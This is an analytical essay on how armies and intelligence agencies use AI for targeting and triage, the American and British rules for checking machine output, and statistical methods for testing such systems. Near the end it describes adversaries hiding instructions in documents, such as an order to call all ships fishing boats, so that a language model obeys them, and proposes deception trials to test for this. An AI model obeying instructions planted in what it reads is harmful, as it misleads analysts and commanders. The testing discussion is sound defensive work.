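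The desired number of strikes seems to have set much of the pace. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel bombed targets from a list compiled over years. When the list ran low, the army used the Gospel to generate hundreds more so that the campaign could continue without a pause, two people familiar with the operation told Dwoskin. By 2 November the IDF had announced that the system had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, an average of about one every three minutes since the attack. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, had argued in a book that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in producing targets.

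The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". That may have been true at the rate the army had chosen. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), think such systems are meant to produce more targets, not to choose them better. Their claim is too broad for a system like the Patriot's, which has to deal with whatever appears on the radar, but it fits the reported use of the Gospel much better.

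### When waiting costs lives

Slower analysis can kill people too. If analysts take an extra hour to confirm a rocket launcher, it may fire on a town. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, told Dwoskin that the faster Israel finds and destroys its enemy's weapons, the shorter the war will be and the fewer people will die. The IDF said its tools had reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate.

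Critics of military AI may give too little weight to deaths caused by delay. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. The cause is identifiable when a mistaken air strike kills a family, but if a delayed strike allows a rocket to kill another family, an investigator may never connect the deaths with the delay.

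Whether delaying a strike to check the target saves lives overall depends partly on how likely the target is to fire in the meantime. Suppose a ten-minute check would reduce the chance of hitting the wrong vehicle from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and a mistaken strike would kill 20 civilians. The check would then save 0.8 lives on average. If the launcher being targeted has a 10 per cent chance of firing during those ten minutes, and would kill five people, the delay would lead to 0.5 deaths on average, so the check is worthwhile. If the chance of firing is 50 per cent, the expected deaths rise to 2.5, more than the check would prevent. The law of war also requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify a target, regardless of the result of this calculation.

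The argument for speed is strongest when the target is a weapon about to fire, and much weaker for the junior suspects on Lavender's list. One of +972's sources said that it wasn't worth investing "manpower and time" in checking them, and that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". But if a man is too unimportant to justify an hour's checking, killing him an hour sooner is unlikely to shorten the war by much. A defender could reply that thousands of junior fighters matter together, but that is a reason to attack many of them eventually, not to kill each one before checking who he was.

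Speed can also come from a cruder method. Dwoskin describes software that estimated how many people remained in a district by counting the mobile phones connected to a nearby mast. The system showed a green light for a building if its estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less. It missed anyone without a working phone, including children who had none and people whose phones were switched off. A soldier said the army might otherwise have telephoned people to check whether they were at home, which would have been more accurate but much slower. It is impossible to tell from his account how many more or fewer people died because the army used the faster method.

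Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser who supports military AI, told Dwoskin that the technology was a "game-changer" for pace but not for quality. It could improve quality if armies used some of the saved time to check results. A former Israeli officer said that image-recognition tools had reduced a week of work to 30 minutes. If the week was 40 hours, analysts could add four hours of checking to each target and still produce almost nine times as many targets as before.

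## Who must check the machine's work, and under what rules?

American rules make analysts and commanders responsible for what they do with a machine's output, but are much vaguer about how anyone must check it. Separate rules cover written analysis, weapons, and attacks. Software that sorts intelligence for a targeting officer can fall outside all three. In June 2026, President Trump cancelled a memorandum on which some of the more detailed requirements depended.

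### What an analyst has to show

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets the basic rules for written analysis. The director of national intelligence approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive does not mention AI. It applies to the finished product, so an analyst has to meet the same standard whether she or a model drafted the text.

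The analyst must describe how good her sources are, including their age, their access and any likely bias. She must keep reported information separate from her own assumptions and judgements, assess other plausible explanations, and acknowledge significant evidence against her view. A summary that changes "might move if fuel arrived" to "is preparing to move" fails several of these requirements.

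Analysts must also express likelihood in fixed terms. British intelligence assessors use a similar scale, with gaps between the bands.

| American term | Meaning | Nearest British term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
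| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

When a language model writes "likely", it may not have estimated a probability. An analyst who leaves the word in her report tells readers that the chance is between 55 and 80 per cent, so she needs a reason to believe that it is.

The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which is how much an analyst trusts the basis for her judgement. It bars her from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. She could write, "The brigade will probably move by Friday. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one informant." A relevance score of 0.83 from a triage model is neither a likelihood nor a confidence level, but a reader could mistake it for either.

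Triage makes it much harder to meet the standard that analysis should draw on all the relevant information available, because an analyst who reads forty intercepts from a queue can't know what is in the thousands below them. Under the directive, analysts should identify both their sources and their methods. On a strict reading, they should add a note such as "Software screened 100,000 intercepts, and analysts read the 400 with the highest scores." But the directive doesn't explicitly apply this to software, and an analyst could reasonably think that her sources are only the intercepts she read.

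Most enforcement comes after publication. Agencies must evaluate their finished products against the standards, train analysts every year and name somebody to handle analysts' complaints. An ombuds at ODNI can counsel analysts, make recommendations and open inquiries, but the directive gives the ombuds no power to withdraw a report. The directive also doesn't require a second analyst to read a report before release, although agencies can require this themselves. Analysts apply the standards according to the time available, so a hurried report may get less scrutiny.

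The directive covers the agencies that the National Security Act lists as the intelligence community. Military commands are not on the list, though the Pentagon can hold their staff to the same standards. It isn't publicly known which rules governed the analyst at a special operations command whose report nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship.

### Labels, audits and the right to reject

Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed a separate directive on AI three days before President Biden left office. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, is the nearest thing to a public American rulebook for machine triage in intelligence agencies. Its main requirements on checking are:

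- Staff remain accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and must be able to challenge, reject or replace its recommendations.
- Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive.
- Agencies must be able to trace AI outputs back to the inputs as far as practicable.
- They must audit their AI periodically, and test it for unexpected changes in performance.
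- They must register each model in a central inventory.

The labelling rule addresses the main problem with the report on the Chinese ship, which is that its readers apparently did not know a chatbot had identified the cargo. But agencies may leave the label off for operational or security reasons, and the directive does not define "substantially influenced". Suppose a model ranks one intercept first out of 100,000, and an analyst listens to it and writes the report herself. The report contains no machine-written text, but she would never have heard the call without the model. Agencies might disagree about whether to label that report.

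Most of the directive, including the labelling rule, does not apply to AI that is free to the public, if the agency uses it lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as the public. An analyst could therefore ask a free chatbot about open sources and paste its answer into a report without a label. These tools probably need labels at least as much as the agency's own, because the agency cannot control when the supplier changes them.

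Agencies audit themselves, decide how often to test, and can waive minimum safeguards if they report the waiver within three days. The directive also does not require that reviewers have enough time to check the machine's work. An analyst with 57 seconds for each intercept is allowed to reject the machine's translation but has no realistic chance of finding out that it is wrong.

### What the June memorandum replaced

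Directive 505 drew partly on National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden issued in October 2024, and the framework that accompanied it. The framework barred agencies from circulating reports based solely on AI output unless the reports carried a warning saying so. Directive 505 required agencies to adopt the framework's list of banned uses and its minimum safeguards, and to assess the impact of their AI in line with the memorandum and the framework.

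On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The banned uses and minimum safeguards in Directive 505 therefore refer to documents that are no longer in force. The directive's requirements for labels, audits and the right to reject don't depend on those documents and may still apply, but there is no public confirmation. A statute summarised in the U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* requires the director to maintain policies on how the agencies buy, build and use AI, so the administration can't leave the agencies without such policies.

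The new memorandum covers all AI in national security, including software that only advises. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must use testing and other measures to ensure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Suppliers may not materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is partly a response to the dispute with Anthropic, but it should also help testers, since a supplier could otherwise change a model after it had passed its tests.

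The memorandum defines those four qualities as properties of the system, and none of the definitions covers whether the person reading the output can tell when it is wrong. A translation model could meet all four and still send an analyst a few mistranslations a day that she would have no time to check. The memorandum does order a training curriculum that covers the limitations of current AI, and it keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the law and protecting civil liberties.

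Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum favors speed or caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the promises about civil liberties lip service. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the memorandum, together with an executive order from the same week, as more cautious than the administration's earlier stance. The memorandum supports both readings because it demands rapid deployment and rigorous testing without specifying which takes priority when they conflict.

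The memorandum ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due by 3 September 2026, and standard testing methods, due by 3 October. The annex will stay secret, and agencies have to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn how demanding the new rules are.

### Thirty days to adopt a new model

The Pentagon had already put speed first in its *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026, which requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of their release, as Kane and Chaudhry explain. The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they come from a statute. Much of the protection against a badly tested triage system comes from policy rather than statute, so the board could remove it without asking Congress.

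Kane and Chaudhry think many of these barriers should have been removed long ago, but they object that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May it raised the number of companies cleared to supply its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing facilities, staff or lawyers. They also point out that hurried testing can be self-defeating, because operators stop trusting a model when unexpected faults appear, and then work around it.

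Their account of the June memorandum is less reliable. They write that it requires new models to be deployed within a month, but the published text uses the phrase "without delay" and sets no such limit. They also complain that it names no office responsible for assurance. The complaint is only partly fair. The memorandum requires the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to write a joint assurance strategy and submit testing methods, but it gives no office the job of checking that agencies follow the strategy, or any new money to do it.

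A thirty-day deadline is not necessarily reckless, because a newer model may make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, in which case delay leaves analysts with the worse tool. The deadline would be safest if staff tried new models on low-risk work first and kept the old one for target intelligence until the results came in. The risk is that a commander takes a model's arrival on a secret network as proof that somebody has tested it for his purpose.

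### A directive about weapons

The Pentagon's best-known policy on military AI is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

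These requirements mostly don't apply to software that only advises. Suppose a model in Maven suggests a building as a target, an officer approves it after 20 seconds, and a cruise missile destroys it. The missile isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person sent it to that building, and the directive's senior review doesn't cover the model that made the suggestion. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does mention functions such as finding possible targets and pointing them out to an operator. But the directive addresses those functions as part of a weapon, and a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need the senior review.

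Drawing the line there makes sense partly because advisory software ranges from targeting tools to spreadsheets, and senior officials could not review all of it. A person who can refuse a recommendation is also a safeguard if he has the time and information to judge it. The line makes much less sense when he approves nearly everything he sees, because the software then selects the targets in practice. A better test might be how often people change the machine's recommendations and whether those changes correct its mistakes.

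The directive's terms are also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for an update. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue one, and there is no public sign of it so far. A new version could cover target recommendations, but the memorandum asks only for a policy on autonomy in weapons that respects the chain of command, so the gap for advisory software may well remain.

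### What a commander has to verify

The law of war applies no matter how a target was selected. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and the Pentagon's law of war manual covers target verification.

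"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. Suppose a commander has a list of 1,000 fixed sites to strike, and his software flags 50 of the records as old. An analyst needs half an hour to compare each one with a recent image, so five analysts could check them all in five hours. If the commander can postpone those 50 strikes until the evening without much harm to the operation, it would be hard to argue that checking was not feasible. Half an hour might be too long if the target is a mobile launcher that is about to fire.

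The legal duty to verify targets has limits as a check on AI. Lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available to him, so he may have acted lawfully on a false report that he had no reason to doubt. The duty doesn't fall directly on an analyst who runs a search at headquarters if she neither plans the attack nor decides on it. If a report omits that a chatbot identified the target, the people with the duty may not know that there is something to verify.

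The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine warns staff to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

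Other parts of the doctrine describe future systems with less human involvement, in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and suggest that fast wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both may be accurate, because the official was describing the present rather than the future.

The doctrine expects AI to corroborate a target by comparing data from several platforms. This would help only if each platform had detected the target separately, instead of repeating the same old database entry.

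The United States launched the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they can make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it isn't legally binding and provides for no inspections. Training alone may also achieve less than intended, since it prevented only some of the errors in Skitka's flight simulator.

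### Fewer people to do the checking

The Pentagon has reduced several of the offices that might apply such rules. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered staff cuts of about half at its independent office for operational testing, which judges whether new systems work in realistic conditions. That year the department also moved to close offices set up under Biden to reduce civilian deaths, and Central Command cut its civilian-harm team to one person.

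The division that helps the rest of the department use AI responsibly is also short of people. It had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while their office was being reorganised. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) reports that a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026.

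The GAO also surveyed officials in charge of ten AI projects, which included tools to identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives their answers:

- Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations.
- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI.
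- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once it was in use.

Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The last answer is still worrying, because monitoring is how an agency would discover that a model no longer recognises what it was built to detect. The principles come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that a memo does not have the force of a department instruction. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's two recommendations, to address the staff shortage and to give the council a formal charter.

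Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that AI is leaving less time to intervene before a strike, and doubted that human approval is enough to keep people in control. Oliverio notes that critics' concerns go beyond weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Directive 3000.09 mostly does not cover these wider concerns.

One major proposal from 2026 concerns autonomous weapons instead. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and authority to test equipment, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That clause may not reach the final law. The command might test equipment more quickly and realistically than an outside office would, but the testers would work for the people who had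 asked for the equipment. The command would also do little to help an analyst decide whether to trust a summary.

### How Britain differs

British practice places similar demands on the analyst and somewhat stricter ones on her organisation. A professional head of intelligence assessment sets common standards across government, including the scale of likelihood above. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. It applies to AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so British officials buying advisory software have less reason to think that the main AI rules don't cover it.

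Britain's intelligence agencies also have an outside overseer, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is a senior judge. The Commissioner's security-cleared inspectors examine how the agencies obtain and use intercepted material and other private data, looking mainly at whether they acted lawfully and proportionately. An inspector could object that a search collected too many people's calls, but would not usually have the remit to check whether a model had missed the important calls.

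The British rules do not show whether analysts follow them, and Britain has no public equivalent of the GAO's survey with which to compare the two countries.

### What an inspector would need

An inspector investigating a false report needs to see what the analyst asked, what the machine answered, which sources it used and what changed between drafts. The public American rules provide for only part of this.

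| Safeguard | What it would allow | Position in the public US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Log of prompts and outputs | An inspector can find where an error began | AI must be auditable; no explicit duty to keep prompts |
| Links to raw sources | A reviewer can open the intercept or image behind each claim | Traceability as far as practicable |
| Labels on AI-made text | A reader knows which claims to check first | Required for intelligence agencies, with exceptions |
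| Power to stop a report | A reviewer can hold a doubtful claim until somebody checks it | Staff can reject AI output; no named reviewer can block a report |
| Cleared outside inspectors | People who did not build or choose the system can examine it | Agencies audit themselves; the GAO and Congress look in from time to time |

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief calls for the analytic standards to cover the data given to a model, a record of the prompts, and the reasons for choosing that model. It proposes building these requirements into the software, which is more likely to work than asking analysts to keep notes that they would fill in last or not at all when busy. ODNI has made a start with a separate standard on citing open and commercial sources, including services that use AI, as Federal News Network reported.

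Logs are useful only if inspectors look in the right place. Suppose an agency's staff enter a million prompts a month, and 100 of them lead to a seriously false claim. An inspector who reads 500 prompts at random has about a 5 per cent chance of finding even one. Now suppose that 2,000 of the prompts fed reports that led to an operation, and 20 of the false claims are among them. If she reads 500 of those instead, she should find about five. She should therefore start from the reports people acted on and work backwards. (These figures are invented.)

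A log of everything analysts ask would also help a foreign spy, because it would reveal what the agency knows and worries about. Agencies can limit who reads it and delete routine entries after a time, but they have to keep the entries behind important reports for longer than an investigation is likely to take.

Secrecy further limits who can check a model's work. Under Directive 505, if a model could reveal the classified material it was trained on, its outputs take the highest classification of any of that material unless existing guidance justifies a lower one. A harmless paragraph from a model trained on Top Secret reports may therefore be Top Secret too. This protects the sources, but fewer people can check the paragraph, and the restriction may exclude outside experts on subjects such as centrifuges or ships' cargo.

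The power to stop a report is the hardest safeguard to design. A reviewer who can block anything may delay a genuine warning, and will get the blame if an attack follows. One compromise would let her hold a report for a fixed time, perhaps an hour, after which a named senior officer could release it with her objection attached. The commander would then get both the warning and the reviewer's doubts about it.

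### One standard or many?

After the Chinese ship episode, officials told CNN that there was no common standard for verifying AI output. There may be good reasons not to have one. A unit watching for missile launches needs a low threshold and quick decisions, while one reviewing old cables can take weeks. Local staff know their material and can respond when snow or a new code word makes a model perform worse. Central rules also go out of date quickly when suppliers release new models every few months. Directive 203 already allows each agency to add its own standards.

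A central office may also have too few staff or act too slowly to do the job. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division would have three people to supervise more than 300 projects. Anyone seeking the coordinating council's approval for a tool in early 2025 would have waited until August.

The case for a common standard is that a planner in one command may act on a report from another without knowing which tool the analyst used or whether her unit requires a second reader. If only some units label AI-written text, the planner also cannot tell whether AI wrote an unlabelled report. The units seem to want more coordination. Six of the ten Pentagon organisations that the GAO surveyed said shared resources and practices would help them, and officials from four had run into problems during the council's long break that more collaboration could have eased.

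These arguments mostly concern different things. The information that accompanies a report has to be uniform, but it could be quite short: which claims came from AI, where the original source is, and whether a person has compared the two. Each unit can still set its own thresholds, choose its model and decide how much to check, since it knows how much time it has. The governance policy that the June memorandum ordered for national security systems could include this minimum requirement, since the policy is supposed to apply across agencies.

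A short common form could still become a formality. The Cipher Brief article warns that analytic standards can become a "performative" exercise, and an analyst in a hurry can tick a box marked "verified" without checking the translation. The form would be harder to fake if she had to enter the page or the minute of the recording that supports the claim. In an emergency, she could leave that line blank and still send the report, and the commander would see that it was blank.

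## What testing would justify trust?

An agency can justify relying on machine triage if it knows how many relevant items the software misses, how many false alarms it raises, and how often analysts catch its mistakes under their usual deadlines. It can measure all three, though misses take much more work to measure. The agency should run the least expensive tests first, because it can skip the rest if the model fails one.

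### Decide what the machine is for

The agency should start by writing down the task, for example "rank intercepted calls in Dari from two provinces so that ten analysts can find references to planned attacks within a day". Passing a test for this task doesn't show that a model can handle Pashto or choose targets. Hughes and colleagues make a similar distinction in their advice to the British government. They want a central scheme to accredit AI systems for robustness, security and transparency, while each organisation tests the systems it uses on its own problem. The scheme would also accredit each organisation's testing methods.

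The agency then has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. In the earlier example with three thresholds, moving from the high setting to the medium one catches 25 more important intercepts and adds about 4,500 false alarms, or 180 for each extra intercept. Moving from medium to low catches four more and adds about 15,000 false alarms, or nearly 3,750 for each. The medium setting is best if a miss does as much harm as 1,000 wasted reviews (200 hours of an analyst's time at 12 minutes each), and the low setting is best if it does as much harm as 5,000.

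The people who will use the results should choose this number before they see any of them. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever error rates the model achieves.

### Test the model on material it has not seen

Held-out data is labelled material that developers keep away from the model during training. Setting aside items at random is often not enough, because one call from a telephone could end up in the training data and another in the test data, and the model could then score well by recognising the number. A fairer test holds out all the material from certain telephones, certain districts and the most recent months, since the model will have to handle new people and new events. The developers also have to set the threshold before testing, because if they try twenty thresholds on the test data and report the best result, that result is partly luck.

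Testers should report results separately for each region, language, sensor and source, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test contains 900 relevant calls in Dari and 100 in Pashto, and the model finds 882 of the Dari calls and 68 of the Pashto calls. Its overall recall is 95 per cent, but it misses nearly a third of the Pashto calls.

A model's recall is hard to establish for groups with few examples. If the test has only 20 relevant calls in some language and the model finds them all, its true recall could still be as low as 86 per cent, because a model with that recall would find all 20 about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To support a recall of 95 per cent in the same way, the model would have to find 59 out of 59. An agency that divides its results by four regions, five languages, three sensors and two kinds of source has 120 combinations, and would need 7,080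 relevant examples to test them all to this standard. Few agencies will have that many, but they can test the combinations that matter most and tell analysts which ones they haven't tested.

### Read a sample of what the machine rejected

Held-out data consists of items somebody has already labelled, so it may not resemble what the machine rejects in use. In the example of 100,000 intercepts, analysts can count the 95 relevant ones the machine found. Any that it missed are among the 94,910 it did not flag, and the most direct way to estimate how many it missed is to read some of the unflagged intercepts. Lawyers have the same problem when software sorts a company's documents for a lawsuit. They have people read a random sample of the discarded documents, and call the share that is relevant the elusion rate.

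Suppose analysts read 3,000 of the discarded intercepts, chosen at random, and find nothing relevant. This sounds reassuring, but it is weak evidence. Any particular missed intercept has a 3,000 in 94,910 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that it is not there is about 0.968. If the machine missed M intercepts, the chance that the sample contains none of them is roughly:

(1 − 3,000 ÷ 94,910)^M

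This chance is just over 5 per cent with 93 misses and just under 5 per cent with 94. The analysts can therefore rule out 94 or more misses at 95 per cent confidence, but not 93. With 93 misses, recall would be 95 ÷ (95 + 93), or about 50 per cent.

To show that recall is at least 95 per cent, the analysts have to rule out more than five misses, because 95 ÷ (95 + 5) = 0.95. The sample must therefore be large enough that it would probably include at least one of six missed intercepts. If n is the sample size:

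(1 − n ÷ 94,910)^6 = 0.05

The sixth root of 0.05 is about 0.607, so n is 39.3 per cent of the pile, or about 37,300.

| Random sample with nothing relevant in it | Misses it cannot rule out | Lowest plausible recall | Shifts needed, at 40 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 282 | 25% | 25 |
| 3,000 | 93 | 50% | 75 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 79% | 250 |
| 37,300 | 5 | 95% | about 930 |

The elusion rate, the share of discarded items that are relevant, can make poor recall look good. If 93 of 94,910 discarded items are relevant, the rate is less than 0.1 per cent. A supplier could truthfully report that figure even though the machine had missed half of the relevant material.

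A good machine could also fail this test. If it had missed five intercepts, a sample of 37,300 would include at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time, and the machine would fail. A machine that had missed only one would pass about 60 per cent of the time. The agency could allow one or two relevant items in the sample, but it would then have to read a larger sample to support the same recall.

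Spreading the work over a month reduces the daily burden. In 30 such days the machine would find 2,850 relevant intercepts and discard about 2.8 million others. If a sample of about 56,000 discards, or fewer than 1,900 a day, contained no relevant intercepts, it would support a recall of 95 per cent for the month. Reading the sample would still take about 47 shifts a day at the usual pace, and recall in any one week could be lower than the monthly average.

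Reading every discarded intercept that scored just below the threshold is a good way to find misses, but it does little to show that there are none among those with lower scores. Suppose 4,910 of the discarded intercepts scored just below the threshold and analysts read them all. If they also read a random sample of 3,000 from the other 90,000 and found no misses, that result would still be compatible with 88 misses among the 90,000.

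### Plant items with known answers

A cheaper method is to mix known relevant items into the incoming material and count how many the machine flags. If it flags all of 59 such items, the agency can say with 95 per cent confidence that the machine's recall for items of that kind is at least 95 per cent. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage, but it does so to test the person watching the screen.

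A test with planted items measures recall only for items like the ones planted. Once an agency uses machine triage, most of the relevant items it knows about are ones the machine flagged. Suppose 70 per cent of the relevant calls are of a familiar type, of which the machine finds 99 per cent, and the rest use new code words, of which it finds 30 per cent. Its true recall is about 78 per cent, but if all the planted calls are familiar ones, the test will give a figure of about 99 per cent.

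Planted items make a better test when they come from outside the machine's own results. They might be intercepts that people found only after another source had reported an event, or intercepts from a period when analysts still listened to everything. Native speakers can also record new calls from a script, preferably over the same network as real calls and with the same background noise. Testers can check for artificial features by asking an analyst, or a simple program, to tell planted calls from real ones. If either can do it easily, the machine may be responding to the same clues.

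Somebody also has to keep a secure list of the planted items and remove them before they reach a report, because a false warning in a real report could cause the kind of incident the test is meant to prevent.

An agency can combine random sampling with planted items. If the machine missed half of the relevant material, a random sample of 3,000 intercepts would be enough to expose the problem, because the sample would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one of the 95 missed intercepts. Planted items can then show more precisely how well the machine handles the types of material the agency already knows about.

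### Put analysts and the machine in the same trial

A model can pass all these tests and still make analysts' work worse. The agency can check for this by running a trial with four arms. The results in this table are invented.

| Arm | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | How well the agency does now | 80% of judgements correct, 12 minutes each |
| Machine alone | What the analysts have to improve on | 90% correct |
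| Analysts with the machine | How well they do together | 92% correct, 5 minutes each |
| Analysts with the machine, which makes planted errors | Whether the analysts are really checking | They accept 40% of wrong outputs and reject 4% of correct ones |

The results from the last arm explain those from the third. Of every 100 outputs, ten are wrong, and analysts correct six of those. They also reject 4 per cent of the 90 correct outputs, which introduces between three and four new errors and leaves about 92 correct. If they rejected 7 per cent of the correct outputs, fewer than 90 would be correct, and the agency would get better results from the machine alone.

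Tests need to measure separately how often analysts accept the machine's errors and how often they reject its correct results, as well as how long analysts take. If testers reported only that accuracy had risen from 80 to 92 per cent, readers would not know that analysts had let four out of ten errors through.

Each analyst should work in every arm that involves people, in random order and on different but equally difficult cases, so that a few skilled analysts do not make one arm look better than it is. Testers need around 100 wrong outputs to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often analysts accept them. They need more if a few careless analysts account for many of the acceptances. At an error rate of 10 per cent, an analyst who reviews forty items per shift sees only four wrong ones, so collecting 100 would take 25 shifts.

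Planting errors speeds up testing and lets testers choose serious ones, such as a translation that leaves out "not". But too many planted errors would make analysts unusually watchful. The aircraft survey by Kahn and colleagues had this problem, because its advice was wrong about half the time. A more realistic trial would keep errors close to their normal rate and last several weeks, so that analysts' attention has time to fade.

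The deadlines have to be realistic too. If analysts will have 57 seconds for each intercept in practice, a trial that gives them 12 minutes will overestimate how many errors they catch. Running the trial at both speeds would show how much accuracy analysts lose by hurrying, which none of the published military experiments has measured.

If analysts answer before they see the machine's advice, as the cadets did, testers can see when the advice changes a right answer to a wrong one. Testers can also measure omission errors by planting relevant calls in the raw stream and counting how many appear in the report that reaches the commander. If the machine flags 95 per cent of the planted calls, analysts listen to 80 per cent of those before the shift ends, and they recognise the importance of 90 per cent of the ones they hear, only 68 per cent will appear in the report.

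### Check each claim against its source

For a language model that writes summaries, the testers have to check sentences as well as labels. They can do this in four steps:

1. Divide the text into single claims. "The general flew to the port to oversee the refuelling" contains three: that he flew there, that refuelling took place, and that it was the reason for his visit.
2. Show a tester one claim at a time, with only the passage that the model cited, and ask whether the passage supports it.
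3. Ask whether the claim is more certain than the passage.
4. Compare the whole text with a list, written beforehand, of facts that any good answer must contain, including evidence against its conclusion.

The second step catches fabrications and false links, and the third catches lost caveats. The fourth catches omissions, but it takes the most work because somebody has to read all the documents to write the list.

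Even a low error rate per claim can produce many faulty reports. If testers check 300 claims and find that the sources support every one, the true rate of unsupported claims could still be 1 per cent. At that rate, about 18 per cent of reports with 20 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. Testers should therefore record how serious each error is, since a wrong date in a background paragraph matters less than a wrong cargo.

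Some test questions should have no answer in the documents, because a model that always finds something to report will invent enemy units. Testers should also repeat questions with different wording and with the documents in a different order, because analysts cannot rely on a judgement that changes from "probably" to "probably not" when the same reports are reordered.

A second language model could do the first round of checking much faster than people. But it might make the same mistakes as the first, so the testers would need to insert unsupported claims and count how many it catches.

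### Have a team try to deceive it

Ordinary tests don't include an adversary who is trying to deceive the system. In a deception trial, a separate team plays that role and tries to hide important activity or fill the queue with decoys. Testers measure how far recall falls, how many hours analysts spend on decoys, and how long it takes someone to become suspicious. The team could first work with only public information about the system, then with a copy of the model, because an adversary might have either.

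An adversary can hide an instruction in a document, such as an order to describe all ships as fishing boats, and a language model may follow it as if it had come from the analyst. When testing a language model, the team should also plant documents like this among ordinary ones.

Damien Tyrrell of Shield AI, which makes military drones, described a similar danger in navigation. He said that bad data that a system relies on is worse than losing the signal altogether, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026), a report from a conference on geospatial intelligence. The report adds that developers lack ways to test GPS-free navigation systems at home. An intelligence agency has less excuse for not testing, since it can run a deception trial with documents and recordings on a closed network.

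### Test again after every update

A test result applies to one version of a model, with one threshold and one set of instructions. After an update, a score of 0.70 may mean something different, so even a better model can flag too many items or too few if the agency keeps the old threshold.

Two versions of a triage system with the same recall may also miss different things. Suppose each finds 950 of the same 1,000 relevant test calls, but the old version found 40 of the 50 calls that the new one misses. Analysts familiar with the old version's weaknesses would not know about the new ones. Testers should compare the versions item by item and look for a pattern in the 40 new misses.

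The agency can also run the new version in the background for a few weeks while analysts continue to use the old one. Reading only the items on which the two disagree takes much less work than reading a random sample of everything. It shows which version is better, but not how many items both miss.

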